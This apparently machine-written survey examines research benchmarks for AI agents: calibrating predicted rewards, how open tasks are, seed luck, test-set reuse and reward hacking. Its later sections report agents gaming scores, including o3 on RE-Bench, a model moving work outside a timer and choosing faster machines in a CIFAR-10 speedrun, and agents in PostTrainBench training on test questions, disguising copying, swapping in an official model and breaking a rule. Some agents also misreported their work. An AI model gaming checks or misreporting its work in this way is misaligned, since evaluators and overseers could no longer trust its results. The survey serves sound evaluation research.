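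Lin and colleagues found the same problem when they trained a version of LM2LM whose predictor kept its 100 initial records throughout. They took pairs of proposals for the same research state and checked how often the predictor put the better one first. Its accuracy fell from 0.72 at step 16 to 0.37 at step 128, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. By then, 55% of the proposals that training encouraged were worse than their group's average, up from 18%. With calibration, the accuracy was still 0.61 at step 128.

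The two versions had trained different proposers by then, so part of the difference could have come from the proposals. To rule this out, Lin and colleagues scored the calibrated version's proposals with both the updated and the original records. At step 128, the predictor was right 61% of the time with the updated records and 44% with the original ones. Because the proposals were the same, this difference must come from the records.

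For example, one NanoChat proposal changed the number of tokens the model processes before each optimizer update. The initial records had no example of this change, and the predictor gave it a reward between 0.7 and 1.25, but its real reward was about −1.46. With fixed records, the share of NanoChat proposals using this change rose from about 30% to 79% by step 64. With calibration, the executor ran seven of these proposals after step 16, and five made the model worse. The predicted reward dropped to −1.66, and the change's share briefly rose to 45% before falling to 8% by step 64.

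LM2LM, which selects the highest-rated proposals for real execution, had an average gain of 17.06, compared with 10.84 when Lin and colleagues selected proposals at random. With random selection, the first batch did not include the bad NanoChat change, which grew to 80% of proposals before a later batch corrected the error. The same first batch included an unusual attention replacement that happened to help one OLMo 3 task. Because of that result, the predictor began to rate the replacement highly. It came to make up 53% of the proposals on held-out OLMo 3 tasks and lowered performance on them.

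Starting with more records also worked fairly well. A version with 200 fixed records, the same number of real experiments as LM2LM, averaged 14.76. Calibration did better, but by less than one might expect from how sharply the predictor's accuracy fell with 100 records.

### Correcting predicted scores

Yang and colleagues use a different correction. Their agents write complete solutions to Kaggle-style competitions, and the world model predicts what would happen if a solution ran, including its leaderboard percentile. The world model is an untrained copy of the agent's small model, so the agent cannot be learning from a stronger model's knowledge. That is possible in LM2LM, where GPT-6 Sol supplies the rewards.

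Their analysis splits a predicted score into the true score, a systematic bias and random noise:

$$\hat r = r + b + \xi$$

Noise makes each update less reliable. Bias is more serious because it limits how good the agent can become, however long it trains. To correct for both, Yang and colleagues execute about 10% of the groups. They use the results to fit a curve that converts predicted scores into more accurate ones, and they give the executed groups more weight when the predictions are noisy. The table shows the 9-billion-parameter agent's average leaderboard percentiles on tasks outside the training set.

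| Reward during training | GPU-hours | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (untrained) | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| real execution | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| predictions only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| predictions with corrections | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

Training on uncorrected predictions produced 71% of the improvement from real execution on MLE-Dojo and 56% on DSBench. Training on corrected predictions used less than a third of the compute and scored slightly higher than training with real execution. The 4-billion-parameter agent showed the same pattern, with GPU-hours falling from 883 to 286. The theory does not explain why corrected predictions should beat real results, so it is safer to conclude only that using less compute did not reduce performance.

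The conversion curve can never reverse the order of two solutions, because a higher predicted score always gets a corrected score at least as high. The proof that the bias shrinks assumes that the predictor's bias preserves the order too. With LM2LM's fixed records, the predicted order was wrong more often than not, and a curve like this could not have corrected it. New records can correct the order, because they can lead the predictor to change its scores for a particular kind of proposal.

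### A better best result from a narrower range

When Si and colleagues trained a proposer on measured results, its ideas became much more alike and its best ones did not improve. LM2LM's best-of-four result roughly doubled, from 11.39 to 23.40. This is encouraging, but the best of four is a much weaker test than the best of the 128 or 256 ideas that Si and colleagues tracked, because the best of so few improves easily when bad proposals become rarer.

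LM2LM's proposals also seem to have become more alike. The difference between the best of four and the average shrank from 19.3 to 6.3 thousandths of a bit per byte. Some of this is due to the loss of very bad proposals, but one change, an optimizer of the same type as Muon, also went from 7% to 78% of the OLMo 3 proposals during training. Of the held-out OLMo 3 proposals that used it, 93% beat the baseline. On NanoChat, where the same change did harm, its share fell to zero. The proposer had learned to match this change to the model. Si and colleagues' proposer could not learn to do this because it was given the same prompt every time.

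The two studies differ in too many other ways to say why the best results improved in one and not the other. LM2LM used a newer model, 40 training tasks, varied histories and a library of changes, while Si and colleagues let their proposer suggest any change to the code. LM2LM also rewarded diversity directly. Si and colleagues had briefly tried a penalty for similar ideas without clear gains, and Lin and colleagues did not test their diversity adjustment separately. Lin and colleagues also did not train a version on measured gains, because they were trying to avoid running the experiments needed to measure them.

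A direct test would involve sampling 128 proposals from the trained model and 128 from the untrained one, all for the same research state, and running them all. At LM2LM's average GPU time per experiment, that would take about 3,500 GPU-hours for a single state, more than all the real experiments behind its training took.

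## How open the tasks are

LM2LM's proposer worked mainly from a library of 40 changes, while Si and colleagues' proposer could rewrite any line of a training script. In both cases, though, researchers had picked the problem and defined the reward. Developers call many tasks of this kind open-ended, but an agent can have a lot of freedom in one respect and none in another. There are five choices to consider:

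1. The question: what to investigate or improve.
2. The method: how to go about it.
3. The measure: which result counts as success.
4. The resources: how much computing time, money and data to use, and how to divide them among experiments.
5. The stopping point: when to abandon an experiment, and when to end the project.

A task leaves a choice free if two agents could decide it differently and both still get a valid score. In MLGym's CIFAR-10 task, the method is free because one agent can redesign the network and another can clean up the training images. An agent that instead studied why the baseline confuses cats with dogs would have nothing to submit, so the question is fixed. Some choices, such as when to stop, are partly free. An MLGym agent can stop at step 5 but cannot continue past step 50.

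Most research gyms fix the metric and leave only the method really open. Nathani and colleagues use "open-ended" differently when they compare benchmarks, for tasks such as language modelling that the research community has not fully solved and that may have several new solutions. An agent can work on such a task without any say in the question or the metric.

### Novelty and learnability

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by the sequence of artifacts a system produces, such as programs or game strategies. An observer studies the artifacts up to time $t$ and predicts the one that will appear at a later time $T$, with error $\ell(t,T)$.

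The system is novel if, for every $t$ and every $T>t$, there is a still later $T'$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In other words, someone who stopped watching at time $t$ would always have a less predictable artifact ahead of them. The system is learnable if, whenever $t<t'<T$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

so that watching for longer makes the predictions better. An open-ended system is both novel and learnable.

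A television showing random noise stops being novel once the observer knows the distribution of the noise, because later pictures are then no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the television to a random channel, it stays surprising but is not learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

The five freedoms describe what a task allows, while the formal definition of open-endedness describes what a system does with that freedom. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as open-ended. During training it kept finding strategies that surprised expert players. People could improve by studying those strategies, but AlphaGo then found others that beat them. Yet its question (how to win at Go) and its measure (winning) were both fixed. Si and colleagues, by contrast, gave their proposer nearly complete freedom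 of method, but training narrowed its ideas so much that an observer would have had little trouble predicting the next one.

The formal definition is also more lenient than it looks. Suppose the record in some speedrun is $1+1/T$ minutes after $T$ attempts, and an observer always predicts that the latest record will stand. The error is then

$$\ell(t,T) = \left(1+\tfrac{1}{t}\right) - \left(1+\tfrac{1}{T}\right) = \tfrac{1}{t} - \tfrac{1}{T}.$$

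This grows with $T$ and shrinks with $t$, so both conditions hold. Yet after attempt 100, all future records can save only 0.6 seconds in total. An observer who worked out the formula would predict every record exactly, so the speedrun would not be novel to that observer. Hughes and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer, and treat humans as the observers who matter most.

### Five tasks compared

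Two benchmarks from late 2026 give agents unusual kinds of freedom. In FrontierML, from the startup Synthetic Sciences, agents must devise their own measures of progress. In SlowLab, an agent runs a simulated greenhouse where every experiment takes half a year. The table compares both benchmarks with three tasks from earlier sections.

| Task | Question | Method | Measure | Resources | Stopping |
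|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLGym's Prisoner's Dilemma | fixed | any strategy in Python | fixed | 50 steps | any time up to step 50 |
| nanoGPT speedrun | fixed | almost any change to the script | fixed | fixed machine for the timed run, free for development | free |
| The AI Scientist without a template | the model proposes, people select | free | the model chooses metrics, a language model judges | fixed budget | set by the pipeline |
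| FrontierML | fixed | free | own working metrics, hidden final evaluation | H100 GPUs for 12 hours | 12-hour limit |
| SlowLab | fixed | six settings per crop | fixed | capped, but the agent schedules them | can end a crop early, not the year |

In MLGym's Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent writes a strategy for 20 rounds against an opponent whose code it can read. The opponent mixes random moves with moves based on the previous round. If its moves depend only on chance and the previous round, the strategy has to cover only 77 situations, which are the opening round and four possible previous outcomes in each of the other 19. A short program can compute the best move in each situation by working backwards from the last round. The agent may write any strategy, but the problem has a known kind of solution, so it hardly fits Nathani and colleagues' description of open-ended research. They acknowledge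 that their games test whether a model can understand and exploit code it can see, and they plan versions with hidden opponents.

The speedrun leaves the method far more open, but the way it measures loss still rules out some methods. Suppose a tokenizer cuts a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens, and a model predicts them with an average loss of 3.28, or 820 in total. Another tokenizer cuts the same text into 200 longer tokens. A model that predicts the text equally well now has a loss of 820/200 = 4.10 per token and misses the target. Losses per token are not comparable across tokenizers, so it makes sense for the rules to keep the tokens fixed. The loss per byte is 0.82 in both cases, so a contest scored per byte could let people change the tokenizer. Letting contestants choose the measure would therefore also give them more methods to choose from.

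Without a template, The AI Scientist had more freedom than the other systems to choose its research question, but people still chose which of its ideas to pursue.

Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, a news report from November 2026, describes 25 research problems, including how to pretrain a language model without backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to adjust each weight. An agent gets 12 hours, H100 GPUs, collections of papers and datasets, and tools for making synthetic data. It cannot see the final evaluation criteria, so it has to design its own tests of its progress. None of the five models compared reached the high-performance level on any problem. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, had a normalized average score of 0.523.

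FrontierML's final measure is also fixed, but it is hidden from the agent. The agent chooses its own metric as a substitute, and if that metric is poor, the agent may spend 12 hours improving the wrong thing. A low score could therefore come from a poorly chosen metric or from a lack of good methods. Running the same agents on the same problems with the final score visible could separate the two causes. Synthetic Sciences has announced the release of 15 of the problems with complete records of the agents' work, and those records should also help.

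### A year of experiments in a greenhouse

*SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) gives the agent little freedom of method, and the difficult choices are about how to use time and equipment. The agent runs four simulated greenhouse compartments for 365 days. Each experiment is one crop grown under six fixed settings, such as daytime temperature and hours of artificial light. A crop takes 180 days, plus two for cleaning, so the site can complete at most eight in the year. The agent cannot change a crop's settings after planting. It can destroy the crop early, but gets nothing for it, and otherwise learns the profit only at harvest. At the end of the year, the agent recommends one set of settings, and a hidden evaluator calculates the profit in three years of weather the agent has not seen.

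Ding and Feng tested three low-cost language models on 48 sites, each with its own hidden crop variety, building and prices. The models' recommendations earned between 28.0 and 29.6 euros per square metre. A grower's standard settings earned 29.3 without any experiments, and a numerical optimizer with the same budget reached 33.6.

The optimizer had a considerable advantage, because it started from the standard settings and Ding and Feng had tuned it on other simulated sites. The models had to start from their own guesses, which were worth 25.4 to 28.4 euros. In a pilot on eight sites, a plain optimizer without that built-in knowledge finished 7.3 euros below the standard settings. Starting knowledge seems to matter a lot when there is time for only eight crops. But the tuned optimizer also improved more on its starting point during the year, gaining 4.3 euros while the models gained at most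 2.7.

The models made little use of their control over timing. They could have left a compartment empty until mid-season and planted it after reading early measurements from the others. Instead, in at least 94% of the campaigns where it could read those measurements, each model waited for the whole first batch to finish before planting again. A model ended a crop early in only one of 288 such campaigns.

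This may not have hurt their results much. The optimizer did stagger its planting and use mid-season predictions, but it earned no more with the measurements than without them. Ding and Feng also gave the evidence from each campaign to other methods, but their new recommendations were not significantly better. The models' main weakness was probably where they started and which settings they tried.

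### Freedom that agents leave unused

Two agent runs in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* are a clearer case of waste. The agents worked on the questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors reviewed the results. Both agents stopped with hours left and less than half of their budget for model calls spent, although they could monitor their spending and their instructions encouraged them to use the budget. They also proposed directions that the reviewers found impressive, then quickly dropped them after tests on poor or synthetic data. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had to judge for themselves whether an idea deserved more time, and they did this badly, whereas a fixed metric and a strong baseline would at least have let them see that they had not succeeded yet.

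Agents also don't always use the freedom to choose their own methods. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) compares four agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 25 scientific machine-learning tasks. Each run had eight H200 GPUs for 12 hours and started from a working baseline. The agents mostly used the same general engineering techniques on every task and rarely tried anything specific to the scientific problem, although the instructions allowed it.

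### MLGym's six levels

Nathani and colleagues rank research agents on a scale that combines freedom with the quality of the results:

| Level | Name | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reproduction | reproduce a published paper, with or without its code |
| 1 | Baseline improvement | improve on a baseline that is not state of the art |
| 2 | State-of-the-art achievement | match the best known method using only the task description and earlier literature |
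| 3 | Novel contribution | invent a method worth publishing at a top conference, for instance one that sets records on several benchmarks |
| 4 | Groundbreaking contribution | identify important questions as well as answers, and produce work worthy of a best-paper award |
| 5 | Long-term research agenda | choose questions and keep making discoveries for weeks, months or years, up to the standard of a Nobel or Turing prize |

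They place MLGym-Bench at Level 1. Tasks that withhold a published method, like those in ResearchGym, are closer to Level 2.

Up to Level 2, a program could do nearly all the grading. The agent doesn't choose the question until Level 4. From that level on, success means winning a prize or an award, which depends on human judgement.

More freedom does not always lead to better research, however, so an agent's level is a poor guide to how much freedom it had. The Muon optimizer was developed in the speedrun, where the question and the measure were both fixed, yet an agent that invented something similar could reasonably be rated Level 3. The version of The AI Scientist that works without a template proposed its own questions, as a Level 4 agent would, but its best-known paper was only good enough for a workshop.

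### For and against a fixed metric

A fixed metric makes results comparable. If two agents both try to reach a loss of 3.28, an evaluator can count which took fewer steps, but if they chose different questions, someone would have to decide whose question was better. A fixed metric also lets an evaluator score results quickly. Scoring a speedrun entry can take minutes, while the team behind the two rejected papers spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs. Prime Intellect doubts that methods from the speedrun would necessarily work at scale, but values the speedrun as a testbed because it gives such quick feedback.

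An agent in a gym cannot improve a score such as validation loss merely by writing well or claiming to have run an experiment. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) studied a more open task, in which nine agents wrote follow-ups to papers by scientists at US national laboratories. The scientists supplied the research directions and listed the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

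Language-model judges do not solve this problem reliably. *MLR-Bench* consists of 201 tasks from machine-learning workshops, in which an agent develops its own idea, runs experiments and writes a paper for automated reviewers to assess. *MLRC-Bench* instead uses seven research competitions with objective metrics. It also had a language model rate how innovative the agents' methods were, and those ratings did not match how well the methods performed. The metric can mislead, since an original idea may fail at first, but it at least depends on the results of running the code.

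Reinforcement learning is another reason to use a fixed metric. GRPO compares attempts within a group, which makes no sense if one is scored by accuracy and another by loss. An agent that could choose its own reward metric could also pick one that is easy to do well on.

The main objection is that choosing the question and the measure is a large part of research. Synthetic Sciences makes this argument for FrontierML, saying that researchers have to work out how to measure progress and how far to trust the measurements. Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of 70 scientific workflows, has a more modest goal. Its developers want agents to do the laborious technical work so that scientists have more time for work such as "defining research questions". *AutoLab* (2026) similarly presents its tasks as a test of "measurable auto-research", not of scientific discovery in the broadest sense.

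The objection is sound, but it applies more to the conclusions people draw from gyms than to the gyms themselves. Fixing the metric is a sensible way to compare methods or train a model to find them. But an agent then gets no credit for noticing that the question is unimportant or the metric misleading, so its score doesn't measure that ability.

Welleck's benchmark is a possible compromise. Scientists choose the direction and the minimum standard, and the agent has more freedom to decide how to carry out the study and what evidence to present. This allows grading without a known right answer, but each new task takes an expert's time, and someone or something has to check the agent's records because the rate of false claims is high.

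### Generated tasks

Generating tasks automatically avoids some of that work. In Cai and Behl's pipeline, GPT-5 chose the questions and measures, but the agents attempting the tasks could not change them. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) also trains research agents in automatically generated environments and tests them on MLGym's 13 tasks.

Generated tasks of this kind let an agent practise on hundreds of datasets, so it can rely less on tricks that suit one of them and may well get better at finding methods. But if every task comes with a question and a metric, the agent never practises choosing either. The same is true of DiscoGen, which generates tasks about designing learning algorithms, and of the DiscoBench benchmark, as long as the generator rather than the agent sets the goal and the score.

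Variety can still make a system more open-ended in the formal sense. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. Its training prioritized the tasks it could learn most from. AdA kept gaining new abilities for about a month, then levelled off because of the limits of the task space and the size of its network. A large supply of generated research tasks might likewise keep an agent producing surprising methods for longer, though it still wouldn't choose what to study.

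## Scores that rise without a better method

Even on a fixed metric, a higher score does not always come from a better method. The attempt may have had a lucky random seed, or the agent may have fitted it to the test data by testing repeatedly. The agent may also have reward-hacked, meaning it raised the score in a way the task's author did not intend and would reject. Each cause needs its own remedy, and a check that catches one can miss the others.

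### Luck among many runs

Suppose an agent makes 100 changes to a training script, none of which has any effect, and keeps the one with the best score. Each run is just another draw from the baseline's own seed noise. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $n$ runs will on average score

$$\mu + c_n\,\sigma, \qquad c_{10}\approx 1.54,\quad c_{50}\approx 2.25,\quad c_{100}\approx 2.51.$$

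Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured $\sigma$ for CIFAR-10 by training the same network 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.15 percentage points after 64 epochs (passes through the training images) and 0.19 after 16. The expected false gains, in percentage points, are therefore:

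| Useless changes tried | 64 epochs | 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

The average accuracy after 64 epochs was 94.42%, so the best of 100 useless changes would score about 94.80%, with 7% fewer errors than the baseline. That would look like modest progress, because the two best methods have been less than one point apart for most of CIFAR-10's history. Picard's *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) found a similar spread across 500 seeds with a different network, where accuracies near 90.5% were as common as those near 91.0%.

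The remedy is to retrain the winner with fresh seeds. Its expected gain then drops to zero, because the new runs weren't used to select it. With eight fresh runs each for the winner and the baseline, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $0.15\sqrt{2/8} = 0.075$ points. A false gain of 0.38 is about five times that, so it would almost never appear again in the new runs.

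Small real gains are expensive to confirm, though. To detect a true gain $\delta$ four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs. For a gain of 0.1 points that is 36 runs of each method, and for 0.05 points it is 144.

The number of runs also has to be set in advance. If an agent can test for significance after every run and stop as soon as it passes, it gets many chances to pass by luck. With ten such tests at the 5% level, it would find a difference about 19% of the time even if there were none.

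According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, agents in earlier speedrun experiments exploited their control over the number of samples to pass the statistical test. The later comparison of 18 models required exactly eight training runs for each record claim, on seeds the agent could not change. The average loss had to be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. A method with a true loss of 3.28 would meet that threshold by luck about once in a thousand claims. But if an agent made a hundred such claims, the chance that at least one passed by luck would be nearly 10%.

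Eight runs per claim use a lot of GPU time, so the stronger models retested borderline results on three seeds and ran all eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. Prime Intellect had given them a figure for the noise that was slightly too high, and in 62 of roughly 100 runs the agent measured it again. Several models also saved compute by comparing two recipes on the same seed, which cancelled some of the noise. This may not work everywhere, because Summers and Dinneen found in 2021 that changing a single bit of the starting weights could produce the full variation between runs. Jordan replicated this but found that it depended on the length of training.

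A lucky run does not necessarily produce a better network. Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test set in half and picked the quarter of the 64-epoch networks that did best on the first half. On the second half, they were only 0.02 points better than average, because they had been lucky with particular images. After very short training, however, the networks that did well on one half tended to do well on the other. A research gym with short runs can therefore produce a network that is better by luck and would also do better on new test images. Only rerunning the method with new seeds would show that it is no better than the baseline.

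### Repeated testing on the same data

An agent can learn a little about a test set's answers from each score it receives. For example, an agent could submit 100 sets of random guesses on a test with 500 yes-or-no questions. About half the sets would score slightly above 50%. If the agent reversed the answers in the other half and took a majority vote across all 100 sets, the combined answers would get about 64% of the test questions right, but still only 50% of new ones. With 10,000 questions, the same procedure would reach only about 53%, so small test sets are much more vulnerable.

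Whenever an agent keeps the changes that raised a score and drops the rest, it carries some information from the test data into its method, even if it doesn't do so deliberately. This can happen with MLGym's `validate` command, and more easily in an overnight run of autoresearch, which checks the same validation data after every experiment.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a way to limit the leak without limiting the number of submissions. Their mechanism reports a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin $\eta$. If $R_S(f_t)$ is the error rate of submission $t$ on the test data, the leaderboard displays

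$$R_t = \begin{cases} R_S(f_t)\ \text{rounded to the nearest multiple of } \eta & \text{if } R_S(f_t) < R_{t-1} - \eta\\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the best error so far is 10% and the margin is one point. If a new submission has an error of 9.4%, the displayed error stays at 10%, but if it has an error of 8.7%, the displayed error drops to 9%. After most submissions, the submitter therefore learns only that the result was not clearly better. With a margin of $\eta$, the displayed error can fall at most about $1/\eta$ times. This keeps the number of possible feedback histories small, which the proof depends on.

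Blum and Hardt show that their leaderboard's error is at most proportional to $(\log k / n)^{1/3}$ for $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples. When a leaderboard reports every score, as Kaggle's did, the error can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises the limit on the error of Blum and Hardt's leaderboard by about 26%, but can increase the error tenfold on one that reports every score.

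The drawback is that the margin hides small gains. An agent that finds five improvements of 0.3 points each and tests them one at a time against a one-point margin would see no change in its score after any of them. If it reverts every change that doesn't raise the score, it would discard all five. Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the margin automatically, based on statistical significance, but a real improvement can still be too small to show.

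The guarantee also weakens when a participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that keeping the error within $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $M\epsilon^{-3}$ test examples for $M$ accounts, ignoring logarithmic factors. Reinforcement learning in a research gym resembles having many accounts, because the model's weights combine what it learned from thousands of separate episodes on the same task.

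In practice, people have overfitted heavily used test sets less than this theory allows. Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures, and retested published models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models ranked in nearly the same order, and gains on the old images came with larger gains on the new ones. If years of reusing the test sets had been the main cause of the drop, the newer models should have lost much of their lead. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public and final scores in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of serious overfitting. Blum and Hardt had found the same in the one competition they examined, where the Ladder's rankings nearly matched Kaggle's.

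This is good evidence that ordinary research on a large test set is fairly safe, but weaker evidence about agents. The people in these studies were mostly trying to build good classifiers, and ImageNet has tens of thousands of test images. A model trained with the score as its reward is under direct pressure to fit whatever raises that score, sometimes on only a few hundred examples. In the maths environment of Si and colleagues, luck also plays some part in the scores because each idea is credited with its best score during training.

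A hidden test set, scored once at the end, would reveal this kind of fitting. Because the answers to well-known benchmarks are public, the test set has to use new data, which costs money to collect. It also becomes less reliable with reuse, because if developers keep choosing between agents by their hidden scores, those scores gradually become validation scores.

### Reward hacking, from RE-Bench to the CIFAR-10 speedrun

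In 2024, METR compared AI agents with human experts on a benchmark called *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues), which gave each participant a starting solution, a machine with one to six H100 GPUs and a way to score progress. In 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had reward-hacked in about 30% of its RE-Bench runs, compared with less than 1% on a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested this was partly because agents could see the scoring function on RE-Bench. o3 is now old, but many research gyms still let agents read the evaluator.

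The future-token leaks in Si and colleagues' nanoGPT environment can happen without anyone intending a hack. If a model writes a faulty attention mechanism by mistake, the loss falls just as far as if it had done so on purpose. The researchers fixed this by predicting one token at a time, which is much slower than scoring a whole passage at once. For the maths task, they kept all the validation code in a separate file that the executor could not read or change.

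In a July 2026 study, one model both beat a record and reward-hacked. Researchers asked Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to train a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as fast as possible on one A100 GPU. The record was 1.98 seconds. Each model got five runs of 100 million tokens, with no internet access.

Fable's real improvement was to train first on images shrunk from 32 × 32 pixels to 24 × 24, then on 28 × 28 images after a few epochs, and finally on full-size images. Small images contain less information, so the network needs slightly more training, but each early step takes much less compute. The technique was already common in ImageNet speedruns but absent from the public CIFAR-10 records. Four of Fable's five runs used some form of it.

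Fable also lowered the measured time without making training faster. In general terms, it moved work to a part of the program that the timer did not cover, and it took advantage of differences between machines and of the GPU's temperature. The researchers separated these effects by running its best solution 200 times under stricter conditions:

| What counts | Time (seconds) | Improvement on the record |
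|---|---|---|
| Real changes only | 1.828 | 7.6% |
| Plus work moved outside the timer | 1.766 | 10.7% |
| Plus choice of faster machines | 1.726 | 12.7% |

About 40% of the apparent improvement in the last row is not real. During the experiment, the timing program showed Fable 22.0% ahead of the record, but it had measured each solution only 4 to 16 times.

Fable's own account did not reliably show which gains were real. It called changes to the algorithm "genuine" but did not use the word for its search for faster machines, so it seems to have recognized the difference. But in one run it took credit for features already in the code it had been given. Some of the gaming began just after the model, which had already decided its work was finished, received an automatic message to keep improving. The researchers' instructions may therefore have contributed to the gaming.

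The other two models could not improve on the record, so the researchers started them from an older, slower solution. Both then improved their times by about 23%. Most of the improvement came from shortening a training schedule that the researchers had lengthened to make sure the baseline reached 94%. The baseline was slower than it needed to be, so the models could make repeatable gains without cheating.

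### PostTrainBench: scores and disqualified runs

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents much more freedom. An agent gets a base model, meaning one that has had no post-training, and ten hours on one H100 GPU to improve the model's score on one benchmark. The agent has internet access but is given no starting code or training data. There are four base models and seven benchmarks, covering subjects such as maths, programming and health advice, which make 28 combinations.

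The agent is not allowed to train on the benchmark's test data, change the evaluation code or submit a different model. A language model then audits the code and training data. If it finds a violation, the run gets the base model's original score.

A benchmark counts more toward the overall score if the developers' own post-training raised scores on it less. An agent's gain over the base models is therefore proportional to the average share it closed of the gap between the base models and the official versions. The last column of the table shows that share, assuming the base score hasn't changed since March.

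| System | Score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5% | 0% |
| Base models with examples in the prompt | 18.1% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 23.2% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5 (August 2026) | 34.1% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5 (August 2026) | 41.8% | 79% |
| Locus with Claude Opus 5 (August 2026) | 44.7% | 85% |
| Official versions | 51.1% | 100% |

The August scores come from Clark's *Import AI 468*. Locus, from the startup Intology, is software that organizes a model's research work. The benchmark's developers verified Locus's result and checked it for contamination. In a variant without the ten-hour limit, Locus reached 51.6% but used more than 4,000 GPU-hours. The abstract of the conference version of *PostTrainBench* gives 27.9% for the best agent, so scores rose quickly over the spring and summer.

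The second row of the table shows that putting a few worked examples in the prompt closes a quarter of the gap without any training, so a small gain may not reflect a better method. Base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format. On a multiple-choice science test where guessing would get 25%, they scored 8.5%. Rank and colleagues expect that agents can reach about 30% mostly by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. This is a real improvement, but it needs no new method. The August scores are well above that level.

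In the March comparison, the audit raised 23 flags for contaminated training data across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and also the most flags, 12 in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags. Some agents loaded the test questions directly. Others copied them into supposedly synthetic examples, wrote training data to match the questions the model had got wrong, or used a public dataset that already contained test questions. In one case, the agent renamed functions, which hid the copying.

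Some violations look more like confusion. The function-calling benchmark stores its test questions under the label "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on them. The same agent produced one of the study's most striking results on this benchmark, training Gemma-3-4B to score 89% when Google's official version scored 67%. That result must have passed the audit, since a flagged run gets the base score, but its reliability depends on how many violations the audit misses.

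In one disallowed submission, Kimi K2.5 turned in the official version of Qwen3-1.7B after several failed attempts to train the model. It disclosed the swap in a code comment. In another run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models, but did so more than four hours later. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see.

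Returning a cheating run to the base score is reasonable for a benchmark but would be a weak deterrent in training. On the programming benchmark, Opus 4.6 gained about 12 points on average. If an agent could gain 50 points by training on the test questions, cheating would have a higher expected reward than honest work unless the audit caught more than 76% of cases. Scoring caught runs below the base score would lower that threshold, but it would also increase the penalty for honest runs flagged by mistake.

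### The cost of checking, and what gets through

*Freezing the evaluator* takes little work, and every gym should do it. It protects the program that computes the score but not everything the score depends on. For example, Fable moved work outside the timer without changing the timer itself. Some metrics are also harder to game than others. Prime Intellect's nanoGPT experiment counted training steps instead of seconds, so a faster machine or a cooler GPU gave no advantage. A separate language model audited every run hourly and found no cheating in hundreds of reports, even though Fable 5 was one of the models it audited. The choice of metric probably explains part of the difference from the CIFAR-10 study, though the rules and the instructions differed too.

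*Auditing the logs* can catch violations that no final test would, such as the use of a forbidden data source. ResearchGym also uses an agent to inspect runs. Audits require model calls and, in difficult cases, many hours of expert time. The CIFAR-10 researchers had to do substantial regrading by hand. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their audit can miss violations and flag honest work. Nobody knows how many violations it missed, so the 23 flags do not give a reliable rate of cheating. Planting known violations in a sample of logs and counting how many the audit finds would give a better estimate.

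A rerun by a third party is the best protection against luck and false reports, but the compute it needs varies widely. Two hundred runs of Fable's CIFAR-10 solution take about six minutes of timed training, while one pass through PostTrainBench's 28 combinations costs up to $840 in GPU time, excluding the cost of the agent. A rerun can also reproduce an exploit. Code that leaks future tokens will leak them on every seed and every machine, so the people doing the rerun need their own evaluator, and preferably new data as well.

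Small exploits are the hardest to find. A loss far below every earlier result makes people look for a bug, but a slightly better score looks like ordinary progress. Letting the GPU cool down before timing saved Fable about 9 milliseconds, or 0.5% of the run. Many nanoGPT speedrun records were also small improvements, so an exploit of that size could pass as part of a normal record unless someone read the code.

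## Whether agents find methods that are new to them

A gain can hold up on fresh seeds and new data, pass an audit, and still come from a technique the model remembered from its training. The withheld-method test is an attempt to find out whether an agent can come up with a good method that nobody has taught it. Researchers take a published paper, keep its data, baselines and evaluator, remove its method, and ask an agent to beat the baselines. They then measure how much of the paper's gain the agent recovers:

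$$\text{share of the known gain} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{published score} - \text{baseline}}$$

A share of 0 means the agent did no better than the baseline, and a share of 1 means it matched the paper's score. Any legitimate way of reaching that score counts, so the agent doesn't have to rediscover the paper's method.

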